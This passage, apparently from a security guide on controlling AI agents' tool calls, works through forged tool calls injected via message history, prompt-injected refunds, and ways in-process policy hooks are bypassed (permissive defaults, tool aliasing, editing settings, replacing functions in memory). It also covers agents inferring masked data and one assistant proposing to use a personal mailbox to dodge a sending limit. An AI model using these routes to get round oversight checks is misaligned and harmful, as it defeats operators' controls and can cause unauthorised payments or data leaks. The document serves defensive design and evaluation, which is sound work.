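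The attacker was also limited to the tools the agent already had. AWS states that a harness with no tools could not run any, and one with a restricted set could run only the tools in that set. At the shop, a forged call to an agent that only looks up deliveries might reveal a customer's address, but could not move money.

This limit is less reassuring when the tools are powerful. Vercel's relay could expose outside tools that look up secrets and deploy software. An operator may also have given an agent more access than intended. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* describes a separate flaw in AgentCore, in which excessive default permissions let anyone who stole one agent's credentials inspect other agents' code and stored conversations. Zenity Labs reported the problem to AWS in December 2025, but the permissions remained in place until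 at least September 2026.

### The dispute over Strands

AWS fixed only its managed service. Ingber and Ivgi say that AgentCore's harness builds on Strands, AWS's open-source SDK for agents, and the Python version of Strands has a similar shortcut. Strands can run a pending tool call from the message history without calling the model.

This shortcut is deliberate, and the Strands Agents release notes list it as a feature. It helps when an application stops after the model proposes a tool call but before the tool runs. For example, if the model proposes a $60 refund and the shop's server restarts a second later, the application can load the saved conversation and complete the refund. Asking the model again would take time and money, and it might propose a different amount.

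A proposal in April 2026 sought to remove the shortcut because it also accepts a call from anyone else who can write to the history. The proposal was closed on 19 June without becoming part of Strands, and The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the code on 5 August. The code also had a narrower path that restores only a call the agent itself had stored before an interruption. That weakens the case for the broader shortcut, although an application that keeps its own copy of the conversation might still need it.

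According to the researchers, AWS replied that this part of security is the customer's responsibility, and changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now warns developers that whoever writes such a call "chooses the tool and its arguments outright". It advises them to build the history from their application's data. If they have to accept history that a caller can influence, it advises them to remove any waiting tool calls first and repeat until none is left, since removing one can expose another.

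AWS's argument is reasonable, because a library cannot determine which of an application's data came from a stranger. The Hacker News also notes that the shortcut does not expose every Strands application to attack. But if the researchers are right about AgentCore, AWS itself let callers supply history to an event loop that treated it as trusted. Other developers will probably make the same mistake, especially if they never read the warning. Turning the shortcut off by default would be safer, because developers who need it would have to enable it.

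Treating the problem as a matter of documentation also makes it harder to find. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, an article for the security company Veracode, Wysopal points out that dependency scanners look for published flaws in particular versions. AWS has published no notice of this problem in Strands. A scanner can therefore report that an application contains Strands, but someone has to trace the history the application gives it to find out whether that history comes from untrusted callers.

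In October 2026 AWS released a related tool that checks calls after the model's turn. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that routes an agent's commands, tool calls and network traffic through a policy engine outside the agent. The engine refuses anything that no rule permits, so a forged call that reaches it would go through only if a rule allowed it. The engine also records earlier actions, so it could limit payments to $100 a day as well as per call.

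Strands Box's policy engine does not check access to files that the operator opens directly to the agent, and a bug in the sandbox's complex code could let a call bypass the policy. The first release was a developer preview that ran only on Macs with Apple processors.

### Keeping callers out of the history

The simplest way to protect the history is to store it on the server. The customer's browser sends only the new message and a session identifier. The shop's server checks that the session belongs to this customer, adds the text to the stored conversation and labels it as the customer's. If the message contains a paragraph that imitates a tool call, that paragraph remains ordinary text. Only the application should be able to write to this store. Otherwise, a compromised reporting program with access to the same database could insert a tool call for a refund.

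The server should also reject any request in which the caller supplies a tool call or a tool result. Rejection is better than silent removal because it leaves a record of the attempt and no edited request to recheck. If a customer could insert a false delivery record showing that the lamp arrived broken, the model might propose the refund itself, and every later check would find a genuine model call. Strands' documentation also warns of this danger and adds that removing forged calls does not make the rest of the history safe.

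Some applications have to let the user's device hold part of the conversation, such as an approval the user has just given. The server can sign this part and check the signature when it comes back. Vercel added signed approvals to version 7 of its AI SDK after fixing a separate flaw in June that had let clients forge approvals. Vercel credits Anthropic's security team and Anthropic's Claude model with helping on that fix. However, developers have to turn the signatures on, and a signature alone does not stop someone from sending a genuine approval twice.

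### Tying each call to a model turn

Provenance can be a record that the dispatching software creates when it receives the model's reply. For the shop's refund, it would work like this:

1. The model proposes a $60 refund. The dispatcher stores the session, the tool, the exact arguments and an expiry time under a random identifier.
2. When a request to run the refund arrives, the dispatcher looks for an unused record that matches it in every detail.
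3. The dispatcher marks the record as used and runs the tool. It does the search and the marking in one step, so that two copies arriving together cannot both succeed.

A request for $6,000 would not match the record, and neither would a second request for $60. A forged call would have no record. The records must be out of reach of the agent's sandbox, since an attacker there could otherwise write one. Vercel's fix follows this pattern. aiAuthZ instead requires each tool call to include the identifier of a verified user message, but that identifier does not prove that the model proposed the call.

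A record of the model's turn is still no substitute for authorisation. With a $100 ceiling on refunds, the two checks together would give these results:

| Proposed refund | Did the model propose it? | Do the rules allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 for a broken lamp | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| $90, forged by a caller | No | Yes | Blocked |
| $60,000, after a prompt injection | Yes | No | Blocked |
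| $90, after an invented complaint | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The dispatcher should make both checks immediately before the tool runs. This includes resumed calls, which need a fresh check for the same reason as refunds queued during an outage. An approval should cover only the exact call the manager saw.

The shop can also use these records to detect forged calls, by comparing its tool log with its log of model replies and investigating any tool call without a matching reply. AgentCore customers who kept both logs could do this for the period before 31 July, since AWS's repair stops new forged calls but does not reveal old ones.

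## Checks inside the agent framework: the Open Agent Passport

A policy check at dispatch can stop a forged or injected call only if the agent framework runs the check before every tool call. The Open Agent Passport (OAP) relies on the framework to do this. APort's *Open Agent Passport (OAP) Specification* is dated 7 March 2026. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the design and a public contest in which people tried to defeat it. Uchibeke founded APort, which develops and runs the main implementation.

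### How OAP decides on a refund

A registry issues and signs an agent's passport, a file that links the agent's identity to the actions it may take. The passport for the online shop's support agent could list refunds as a capability, with a limit of US$100 each and a few accepted reasons, such as damage in transit. The passport also has a status, which the shop can change from active to suspended, and an assurance level, which shows how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's owner.

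A policy pack contains the rules for one kind of action. In March 2026, OAP had 21 packs for actions such as payments, file access and shell commands. Each pack's name includes a version number. The refund pack requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and compares them with the limits in the passport, so the same pack can serve one agent with a $100 limit and another with a $500 limit.

The hook delays each tool call until a decision arrives. When the support agent proposes a $60 refund for a broken lamp, OAP goes through these steps:

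1. It denies the call if the passport's status is anything but active.
2. It denies the call if the passport does not list refunds.
3. It looks for the refund pack, and denies the call if there isn't one.
4. It compares the passport's assurance level with the pack's minimum, which for refunds is a check of the owner through GitHub.
5. It tests the pack's rules, each of which describes a reason to refuse: an amount over the limit, an unsupported currency or an unlisted reason code. None applies to the lamp.
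6. If the passport requires human approval, it returns "escalate" instead of a decision. The March implementation did not support this yet.
7. Otherwise, it allows the call.

OAP signs a record of every decision, including a code for the reason. A $600 refund would fail at step 5 with the code for an exceeded limit, and the agent could use that code to explain the refusal to the customer. No step involves a language model, so the same call, passport and pack always give the same result.

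The published version omits some checks that developers would need to add. Uchibeke writes that the implementation verifies the passport's signature on every call, but the algorithm in the paper omits this step. Code that followed only the listed steps would accept a passport in which someone had raised the limit to $10,000. The sample refund pack also does not check which order or card a refund belongs to. It tests only whether the amount is too high, so a negative amount would pass, much like the special value that got past ScopeGate's early prototype.

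OAP evaluates each call separately, like the engines that Tallam criticises, so its rules cannot track the running total needed to enforce the sample passport's daily cap. Uchibeke plans to add this in version 1.1.

### The assumption behind non-bypassability

Uchibeke defines non-bypassability as the property that a tool call cannot run unless OAP has allowed it. The paper claims this property holds if the framework correctly runs the hook, the engine evaluates rules consistently, and nobody has stolen the signing keys. The claim depends mostly on the first condition, because OAP cannot block calls that never reach it. Uchibeke acknowledges this and presents the result as a proposition that depends on "platform trust" rather than as a theorem.

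APort's documentation is less careful. *Security Model & Trust Boundaries* states that the "agent cannot bypass this", but also lists "tools cannot bypass hooks" among the things users have to trust.

The claim is reasonable for an agent that can only propose calls to a fixed set of tools, because a prompt injection can change what the agent proposes but not the code that runs the hook. The claim becomes doubtful when the agent can run programs or edit files, or when a developer has connected the hook badly.

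Some code may reach a tool without going through the framework. For example, a nightly job written before the shop installed OAP might settle overdue claims by calling the refund function directly. An agent with a command line poses a bigger problem, because the hook checks the command that starts a program but not what the program does afterwards. If the program can read the payment key, it can contact the payment provider itself. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA security guidance that describes the same limitation of application-level checks.

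An integration can also leave out the hook, or attach it where it has no effect. OAP needs a separate adapter for each framework, and the one for LangChain uses a callback that runs when a tool starts. If that callback's return value cannot stop a call, as was the case for the callbacks Mellafe Zuvic found, the adapter has to block the call another way, such as by throwing an exception that the framework does not suppress. The hook must also cover shortcuts such as the one in Strands that runs a pending call from the message history.

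Settings can weaken or remove the check. According to APort, its software by default blocks any tool it cannot match to a policy, but the allowUnmappedTools option lets these tools run without authorisation. APort's sample configuration for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, turns this option on. If the shop's own staff wrote its refund tool, the software could easily fail to match it to a policy, and a developer who copied the sample would then have installed OAP without protecting refunds.

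Another setting disables the plugin completely. APort does not consider this a vulnerability, because anyone who can edit the configuration file can also replace the agent's program. This argument holds for an intruder with full access to the machine but is less convincing for an agent, whose file-editing tool might be able to change a configuration file in the user's folder but not the installed software. OAP can check the agent's file edits, but the policy must then cover every tool and command that could change that file.

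The hook and the agent also often run in the same process, which means they are parts of one running program and share its memory. In Python, code can usually replace functions used by other code in the same process, including the function that performs the check. A malicious plugin could do this without changing any file.

If a call skips the hook, OAP's log contains no entry for it, so only a comparison with the payment provider's records would reveal it.

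### What the public contest tested

In APort's contest, participants chatted with an AI banking agent and tried to get it to transfer money. The contest had five tiers, with a $5,000 prize for defeating the highest. By March 2026, OAP had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions and denied 2,419 of the calls (54.5%).

Participants got a transfer in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) at Tier 1, where the policy was permissive, and in none of 879 attempts at Tier 5, where it was restrictive. Nobody claimed the $5,000.

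OAP was in place at both tiers, so the comparison does not show what happens without a check. The Tier 1 policy let the agent pay anyone. Participants persuaded the model to propose a transfer in 586 attempts, and the engine correctly allowed 581 of them. (The other seven successes date from a trial period before APort had fully connected OAP.) At Tier 5, the passport granted no payment capability, so an engine that refused everything would have got the same perfect score. The March paper's description of the tiers confirms that Tier 5 allowed no payments, as does *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a later study of the contest, although one passage in the March paper implies that payments to listed recipients were possible. *APort Vault* adds that the Tier 5 prompt instructed the model to call the transfer tool and included an assurance that a guard would intercept the call.

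The number of attempts also limits what the zero can show. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the probability of no success in 879 attempts would be (1 − p)⁸⁷⁹. This falls to 5% at

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879) ≈ 0.34%.

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1 in 290. The attempts were probably not independent, since a participant can make several in one session and learn from each. In the later study, Uchibeke uses a more cautious bound of 3 divided by the number of sessions. If the 879 attempts had come from 300 sessions, for example, that bound would be 1%.

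The later study also makes a fairer comparison. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 contest attacks against 14 models, with and without OAP's check, under the same policy. At Levels 2 to 4, the policy allowed payments only to approved recipients, so the check had to distinguish permitted payments from forbidden ones.

| Test | What the policy allowed | Attempts or runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, Tier 1, with OAP | Payments to anyone | 788 | 588 payments |
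| Contest, Tier 5, with OAP | No payments | 879 | No payments |
| Replay, Levels 2 to 4, model alone | Payments to approved recipients | 76,842 | 140 forbidden payments |
| Replay, Levels 2 to 4, with OAP | Payments to approved recipients | 69,297 | No forbidden payments |

The engine also released 25,370 permitted payments in the last of these tests, so it did not succeed by refusing everything. In runs matched exactly by model and attack, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it. This comparison is much better evidence than the contest that the check adds something to the model's own judgement. The added protection was small in absolute terms, because the models alone made a forbidden payment in only 0.18% of runs, and half of these cases came from 2 of 790 sessions. At Level 4, the engine also demanded a confirmation code that the published policy pack does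 not check, so that result is weak evidence about the published pack.

The contest's 74.6% is a poor estimate of how often people can persuade models in general. When Uchibeke replayed the Level 1 attacks on the 14 models without the check, only 10.9% of runs produced a payment request. Contest participants could adapt to the model's answers, and they faced a different set-up.

Neither study tested whether an attacker can bypass the hook, so neither provides evidence that it is non-bypassable. The participants could only send messages, and the test software ran the check on every transfer. They had no other route to the payment tool, no access to the settings and no way to run code inside the agent. The contest would have given the same result even if APort had left the hook off some other tool. The studies do support the claim that persuading the model does not change the policy's decision,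 which matters for any agent that strangers can talk to.

### What Microsoft says about its own toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also puts its policy check inside the agent's program. In a loan-agent example from May, Microsoft (2026) describes the toolkit's protections and audit log as running "in the same process". Microsoft's *Architecture* page explains that the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter, which runs the agent's code, so malicious Python code inside the agent is on the same side of the boundary as the check. Microsoft correctly notes that all Python agent frameworks have this boundary, but that does not make the toolkit any safer.

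Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware rather than operating-system or hardware isolation. It also states that the toolkit denies a call if an error occurs during policy evaluation, but allows every call if no policies are loaded. A developer who adds the toolkit and forgets the policy files could see "governed" on the dashboard while the agent runs without any policies.

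This is at odds with Microsoft's launch announcement, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, which advises developers to "make security the default, not an add-on". OAP's algorithm is safer here because it denies a call when it finds no policy pack. The toolkit's default could matter even more if Microsoft adopts its proposed loader for signed policies, since an engine might be left with no policy if its only one failed verification.

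Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists other ways a configuration can defeat the check. One is to leave the toolkit in permissive mode, which allows everything by default. Another is tool aliasing, where a rule that blocks a tool by name misses the same tool registered under a different name. Microsoft credits an outside team, Periculo, with finding these problems.

Microsoft recommends strict mode, which denies every action that no rule allows. Strict mode would block the shop's refund tool under an unfamiliar name instead of letting it run without a limit. Microsoft also suggests matching tool names by pattern, but that is weaker because nobody can write a pattern for every name a developer might choose.

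This list is more useful to an operator than a contest score because it identifies specific faults that staff can look for in their own installation. The toolkit includes commands that report which policies it has loaded.

### Why developers use hooks anyway

A check in the same process can be very fast. Microsoft reports that evaluating a policy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is the entire delay for a single agent in a single process. In Uchibeke's measurements, OAP's hosted service took a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting the network trip, and the local version took 174 because it started a new Python process for each check. For a task with 20 tool calls, the checks would take less than 2 milliseconds in total with Microsoft's system, about 1.1 seconds with OAP's hosted service and about 3.5 seconds with its local version. Even the hosted service is fast enough for most agents,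 because their models and tools often take seconds to respond.

A hook can also use information that a network filter may never receive. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to the messaging service Slack. Posting a meeting summary there is harmless, but it becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. A hook in the agent's program can check what the agent has read, whereas a network filter may have only an encrypted message to Slack.

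Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a newer part of the toolkit, uses this advantage. It defines eight points at which a policy can apply, including before and after each call to a model or tool. At each point, the agent's program supplies a description of the situation, such as the user's role and earlier tool calls, and then carries out the verdict. This gives the check more context, but the operator has to trust the program both to describe the situation accurately and to enforce the verdict. An attacker who controls the program can leave the confidential document out of the description or ignore a denial.

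Ease of adoption may be the strongest argument for checks inside the framework. The toolkit has more than 20 adapters that use the frameworks' existing extension points, and adding it usually takes a few lines of configuration, according to *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site. The shop could put its $100 ceiling in a hook in an afternoon, while moving its payment key to a separate service could take weeks. It would be wrong to delay the hook until the separate service is ready. A hook works well against a model that makes mistakes or obeys a stranger, which is the more common danger for a support agent, but it is much weaker against malicious code in the agent's program.

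### Isolating the check

The policy engine can run outside the agent's process. Mosiddi's post describes a sidecar, a second container that runs next to the agent's container and holds the engine. Code in the agent then cannot access the engine's memory, so it cannot rewrite the rules held there.

The agent's program can still skip the engine if the hook that consults it remains in the agent and the agent can call the tools directly. The shop therefore has to move the payment key out of the agent's process as well. A separate program could hold the key, consult the engine about each refund and contact the payment provider only if the engine allows the refund. Malicious code in the agent that skipped the hook would then have no key to make payments with. Protection is stronger still if the target itself refuses unapproved calls.

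The shop also needs to block the agent from reaching the payment provider directly. In Kubernetes, an agent and its sidecar share one network address, so an ordinary network rule cannot block the agent without also blocking the sidecar. The shop would have to run the program that holds the key separately from the agent, or use a tool that controls each container's traffic.

For high-security systems, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container with the check inside it. This protects other agents and the host machine if one agent goes wrong, but it leaves the hook within reach of the agent's own code. An operator could combine the two arrangements by giving each agent its own container and keeping the engine and credentials outside it.

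A policy engine with a mathematically verified core still needs to be isolated from the agent. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an engine whose core was verified with Lean, a computer proof checker. The engine can enforce limits that OAP's rules cannot, such as sending a report only once, and it counts each attempt before the tool runs, so failed calls also count towards the limit. But the proofs assume that nobody can modify the engine or the code that dispatches calls. The barrier between agent and engine relies on ordinary Python objects, which, as the paper states, "does not isolate arbitrary Python code".

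### Protecting the settings and testing every tool

Like the policy store, the hook's settings belong where the agent cannot write to them. This applies particularly to the coding editor Cursor, where APort's installer writes the settings to a file in the user's home folder. An agent running under that user's account could normally edit the file.

The passport needs the same protection. In OAP's local mode, it is a file on the agent's machine, and APort warns that someone could modify it. Local mode apparently doesn't rely on a signature check, since that would detect the change. The hosted mode keeps the passport on APort's servers, so an edit on the agent's machine can't raise the refund limit, but the operator depends on APort to keep the service available and run it honestly. By default, the software denies calls if it cannot reach the service.

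The agent should also refuse to start if the hook is missing or no policy has loaded. Microsoft is working on a warning for when no policy has loaded, but staff can overlook a warning for months, whereas they would notice within minutes that an agent hadn't started.

None of these measures shows whether the hook covers every tool. *Open Agent Passport (OAP) v1.0* lists conformance tests for file formats, policy decisions, signatures and response times, but none for whether each tool in an installation reaches the hook. Microsoft has conformance tests for its framework adapters. Those can show that an adapter works, but not that a particular developer has connected it everywhere. The shop has to test this itself, and could do so as follows:

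1. Get the list of tools from the running agent, because the documentation may be out of date.
2. On a test system, replace the action of each tool with a counter, and load a policy that denies everything.
3. Call every tool by each available route, including sub-agents, resumed sessions and alternative names.
4. Stop the release if any counter is above zero, because that call ran despite the policy.
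5. Allow one tool at a time and repeat the test, to confirm that the counters work.

The test should run after every change to the agent or its framework. If a developer adds a tool to send gift vouchers and forgets to add the hook, the tool's counter will reach one and the release will stop.

Such a test covers only the tools on the list. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard*, for example, applies one set of rules to ten coding agents through a small adapter for each. This keeps the rules consistent, but *agent-guard* inspects only shell commands, so it would miss a file change made with an agent's built-in editor. The test would also miss the shop's nightly job that calls the refund function, because that job isn't a tool. To find routes like this, staff can search the code for every use of the payment key and block all outgoing connections that the agent doesn't need.

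## A gateway that alone holds the credentials: KedgeFlow

Keeping the shop's payment key in a separate gateway is a form of credential isolation. If an agent skips the SDK and calls the payment provider directly, the provider rejects the request because it lacks a valid key.

The gateway still needs a rule for when to use the key. If it used the key for any request from a known agent, a prompt-injected agent could get a $60,000 refund just by asking. In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) propose that the gateway act only when it has a permission for that exact action, and use each permission only once. Their design, published in October 2026, is a specification with a partial implementation. It is meant for company agents that change important systems, such as servers and databases.

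### One refund from proposal to recorded outcome

He and Yu's example is an agent that takes a server out of service, but the same steps fit the shop's $60 refund:

1. Proposal: the agent's software records the tool, the payment to refund, the amount and the version number of the provider's payment record. The agent cannot change these details later without starting again.
2. Admission: a controller outside the agent checks the proposal against the policy and asks for evidence, such as a delivery record or a manager's approval. A claim of approval in the model's or a tool's text does not count.
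3. Grant: an issuing service signs a permission for this caller to make this refund through this gateway before a set time. The grant refers to an allowance, which works only once.
4. Check: the agent sends its call and the grant to the gateway, which verifies the caller and the signature and compares every detail of the call with the grant.
5. Claim: the gateway marks the allowance as used in a database that all the gateways share.
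6. Exchange: the gateway obtains a credential for the payment provider through token exchange. It never passes on the agent's own token.
7. Dispatch: the gateway confirms that the policy is still current and sends the request.
8. Outcome: the gateway records the result, or "unknown" if it cannot tell what happened.

The gateway claims the allowance before it has a credential, so a failure at step 6 wastes an approval. Claiming the allowance after the payment would be worse, because a crash between the payment and the claim would leave a used allowance marked as unused.

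If staff lower the refund ceiling to $50 after the grant has gone out, the check at step 7 makes the gateway refuse the refund because the grant refers to an outdated policy. But a policy change can't recall a request the gateway has already sent.

The version number protects against changes at the provider. If someone has already refunded the lamp by hand, the payment record has a new version and the agent's refund should fail. This is reliable only if the provider compares the version and issues the refund in a single step. If the gateway instead compares the version just before sending the request, someone can still change the record in between. The shop would have to find out whether its provider supports the single-step check.

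### Altered amounts, duplicate calls and lost replies

Suppose the agent obtains a grant for $60, reads a planted instruction, and sends a call for $6,000 with the same grant. The grant is genuine, so a gateway that checked only the signature would pay. KedgeFlow's gateway compares the amounts at step 4 and refuses the call because they differ. It has not yet changed the allowance, so the agent can still make the $60 refund.

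Reuse is harder to prevent when two of the agent's tasks present one grant to two gateways at the same moment. A gateway has to look up the grant and mark its use in one step, as with the dispatcher's record of each model call. KedgeFlow does this in the database that all the gateways share, so the gateway handling the later call finds the allowance already used.

The provider may pay the $60 refund and then lose its connection before confirming. The gateway cannot distinguish this from a refund that never happened, and a second attempt could bring the total refunded to $120. KedgeFlow therefore records the outcome as "unknown", keeps the allowance marked as used, and refuses the retry. Staff or software can then ask the provider whether it paid. If the provider reports a payment that matches the recorded attempt, the record changes to "committed". If there was no payment, the shop has to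 approve a new refund, and it should first check that the original request is not just delayed.

A customer whose refund actually failed has to wait meanwhile. Many payment services can recognise a repeated request by its key, which would let the shop retry safely. ScopeGate requires this safeguard. KedgeFlow's caution is more useful with targets that lack it.

### What He and Yu prove

He and Yu state two properties. The first is that at most one attempt can claim each allowance. A claim succeeds only if the allowance is unused, and the same operation marks it as used, so no later claim can succeed. Replacing a grant does not create a second allowance, because the old grant stops working if the replacement comes first, and the replacement fails if the claim comes first.

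This depends on three assumptions:

- Issuing, replacing and claiming grants all use the same lasting record.
- Nobody can return that record to an earlier state.
- Every protected request needs a successful claim.

Ordinary maintenance can break the second assumption. If the database fails and staff restore a backup from ten minutes earlier, any allowance used in those ten minutes becomes available again, and an unexpired grant would work twice.

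The second property concerns requests that the gateway sends. Each one must have a matching grant, a successful claim and a later authorisation for the same attempt, in the order

claim ≺ authorisation ≺ dispatch,

where ≺ means "comes before". It holds even if an attacker controls everything the agent proposes. It also needs more assumptions: a trustworthy issuer that is independent of the agent, correct identification of the caller, signatures that nobody can forge, the same shared record, and no protected route around the gateway.

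Neither property guarantees that the target carries out an action exactly once or stops the shop from approving the same refund twice. If two agents each propose a refund for the same lamp and the admission controller accepts both, there are two valid allowances and the customer gets $120.

Actions that are safe separately can also cause harm together. He and Yu describe a service that has three servers and needs at least two. Two agents each get permission to take a different server out of service, and each approval is reasonable when given. If both go ahead, only one server remains. Preventing this would require a shared system for reserving capacity, which KedgeFlow does not yet have.

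### Test results and their limits

The implementation passed all 58 of its tests, including 12 attack scenarios. The main results were:

| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous claims on 82 allowances | 6,560 claims | One success per allowance |
| Simultaneous gateway calls with one grant | 32 calls | One effect, 31 refusals |
| Retry after a lost response | 2 calls | One effect, no second dispatch |
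| Altered details, false approvals, or missing or invalid grants | 8 scenarios | No effect |
| Harmful action under a permissive policy | 1 call | The action took effect |
| Alternative routes to the target | 3 attempts | No effect |

In the largest test, either 32 or 128 callers competed for each allowance. The test made no calls to a target, so it covered only how callers claim allowances. The 82 clean results alone would be modest evidence. By the same calculation as for APort's contest, a fault affecting about 3.6% of allowances would have a 5% chance of going unnoticed. The proof is a better reason for confidence, and the test revealed no obvious error in how the code applied it.

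KedgeFlow does not protect against a mistaken policy. He and Yu deliberately wrote a permissive policy that allowed an undesirable action, and the gateway carried it out with a valid grant and a correct record. If a member of staff at the shop typed a refund ceiling of $10,000 by mistake, KedgeFlow would pay an approved $9,000 refund exactly once.

All the tests ran on one computer, including the three copies of the database, and no test crashed a copy or cut it off from the others. The target was a mock that checked versions reliably, and test scripts supplied the approvals and some of the identities. None of the tests used a language model, which matters little for the gateway because it is supposed to work whatever the agent sends. The missing admission service is a serious gap, because the properties depend on sound approvals and an operator would have to build the service that issues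 them.

Crash recovery is also unfinished. He and Yu found five points at which a crash could leave an allowance used without a recorded outcome. The implementation cannot yet repair such cases, so staff would have to investigate them by hand.

### Filtering what the agent reads

A single-use grant suits a refund, but an agent can also do harm by reading. If the support agent is allowed to look up an order and the reply includes the customer's home address and other private details, the model may repeat them to a stranger. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at the software company Redpanda Data address this with Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a design they published in August 2026 in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*.

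OBPE is a gateway that holds the credential for the data source. It can refuse an agent's request, hold it for approval, or narrow it, for example to one customer's orders. When the reply comes back, OBPE removes records and fields that the agent is not allowed to see and masks sensitive text in the rest.

Two policies apply to each call. The data owner's policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a second policy can only restrict this further for a particular agent. The developer of the shop's support agent could therefore hide addresses from it but could not give it a field that the data owner had withheld.

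The evaluation used 71 tasks on imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products in which companies track work and support requests. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI took part, and the experiment comprised 3,621 trials across 17 combinations of model and protection. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents with OBPE as well. The table also includes agents with neither:

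| Outcome | No protection | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did permitted work without a failure or leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

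With the prompt rules in place, most of the models' answers no longer contained protected values, but the values had still reached the model in over half the trials. In a separate test, a second model reviewed each answer, but this had the same weakness because the review came after the agent had read the data and made its changes.

Some task variants counted more heavily in these percentages than others. When Millstone and colleagues weighted each group of related tasks equally, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). A fault in the imitation software affected 116 trials, but excluding them lowered the estimate only to 40.5 points.

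The fall in completed tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% doesn't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. The policy was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and the judges counted each of those as a failure to do what the user asked. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to estimate the rate of obstruction. A language model judged whether the agents had completed their tasks, and a second judge gave lower figures with the same pattern.

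### Working out hidden values from permitted answers

Four answers in the 1,065 trials with full OBPE contained an exact protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual email format. Hiding Ana Silva's address achieves little if the shop's agent can see her name and knows that staff addresses follow the pattern firstname.surname.

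In another trial, OBPE masked the email addresses in the replies but still let the agent search by them and see the number of matches. The agent learned that two addresses contained "@partner", one contained "yara" and one contained "singh". With enough such searches, it could reconstruct a masked address piece by piece.

Forbidding searches on hidden fields would be the simplest defence, but some legitimate rules rely on them, such as a rule that shows each manager only their own team's records, so OBPE would have to distinguish conditions set by the policy from those chosen by the agent. Other options are to round the counts, withhold results for very small groups, or limit the number of related searches. Millstone and colleagues tested none of these, so an operator should treat a hidden field as hard to read rather than secret.

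### Making the gateway the only route

Both designs depend on the agent having no other way to reach the target. The first task is therefore to list everything that can produce the protected effect. For refunds, this includes the payment provider's interface, its administration website, old scheduled jobs, remote logins and any other agents with access.

An agent may find a forgotten route without an attacker's help. The Hacker News' *Radio With No Radar* (2026) describes an assistant whose mass email failed because it exceeded a limit on recipients. The assistant also had access to an employee's personal mailbox and offered to send the messages from there. The employee approved without noticing that this avoided the company's limit, which covered only the first route.

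Network rules can close many of the routes. The setup in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* blocks all outgoing connections from the agent except those to the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up internet addresses. The agent cannot reach even Kubernetes' own control interface. The rules have to identify the model provider by name because its IP addresses change. Some cloud platforms support name-based rules directly, but Amazon's Kubernetes service needs extra software. The connection to the model provider has to stay open, so anything the agent can read may still leave the company through it.

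Next, the operator has to remove credentials that the agent inherits from its surroundings. GitHub runs coding agents in virtual machines where, by default, every program can read secrets in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company now puts the agent in its own container, gives the credentials for tools only to a gateway, and keeps the model provider's token in a separate proxy. The agent can still read much of the machine's file system because it needs compilers and other tools, but GitHub hides selected folders by covering them with empty ones. GitHub calls this a trade-off between security and usefulness.

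Anthropic made a similar change to its hosted agents, which had run model-written code in the same container as the credentials. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that limiting what each token can do relies on a guess about what a model cannot achieve with a limited token, and models keep improving. Anthropic therefore moved the tokens to a vault, and a proxy fetches them for tool calls. The argument is sound, but it supports using both the vault and limited tokens, because a prompt-injected agent can still ask the proxy to use a token.

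Some command-line tools will not run without a key. For these, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes putting only a placeholder in the agent's environment. The real key replaces it as the request leaves, and only if the request goes to an approved domain. This stops the agent from leaking the key, but it does not limit a refund to $100, because requests for larger refunds go to the same approved domain. In aiAuthZ, the gateway fills in the placeholder only after it has authorised the call. Kodathala ranks this above network rules, and both above a scan of the agent's configuration. The order is reasonable, since a scan finds mistakes but blocks nothing once the agent is running.

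Finally, the target itself should accept changes only from the gateway's identity or from short-lived identities that the gateway creates. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), an earlier design for cloud systems, makes this a condition of its guarantee. Administrators have separate accounts for emergencies, with their own login and audit. The shop must make sure no agent runs under such an account.

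A target system can also enforce the gateway's most important rules itself. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Kubernetes refuses an agent's request to reduce a service to zero copies, even if the agent has bypassed the gateway with a stolen token. However, the sample rule applies only to the agents' own accounts, and the credentials for making changes belong to the tool servers behind the gateway. The rule has to cover the tool servers' accounts too, as it does in the paper's full design. The paper reports no measurements, so it is useful as a plan for operators to test.

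An agent without credentials can still do harm through the actions it is permitted to take. GitHub notes that an agent without secrets could still flood a project with pointless reports. GitHub's agents therefore only prepare their changes, and a separate stage checks them after the agent has finished. That stage can limit the kind and number of changes, for example to three proposed code changes per run.

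### Delay

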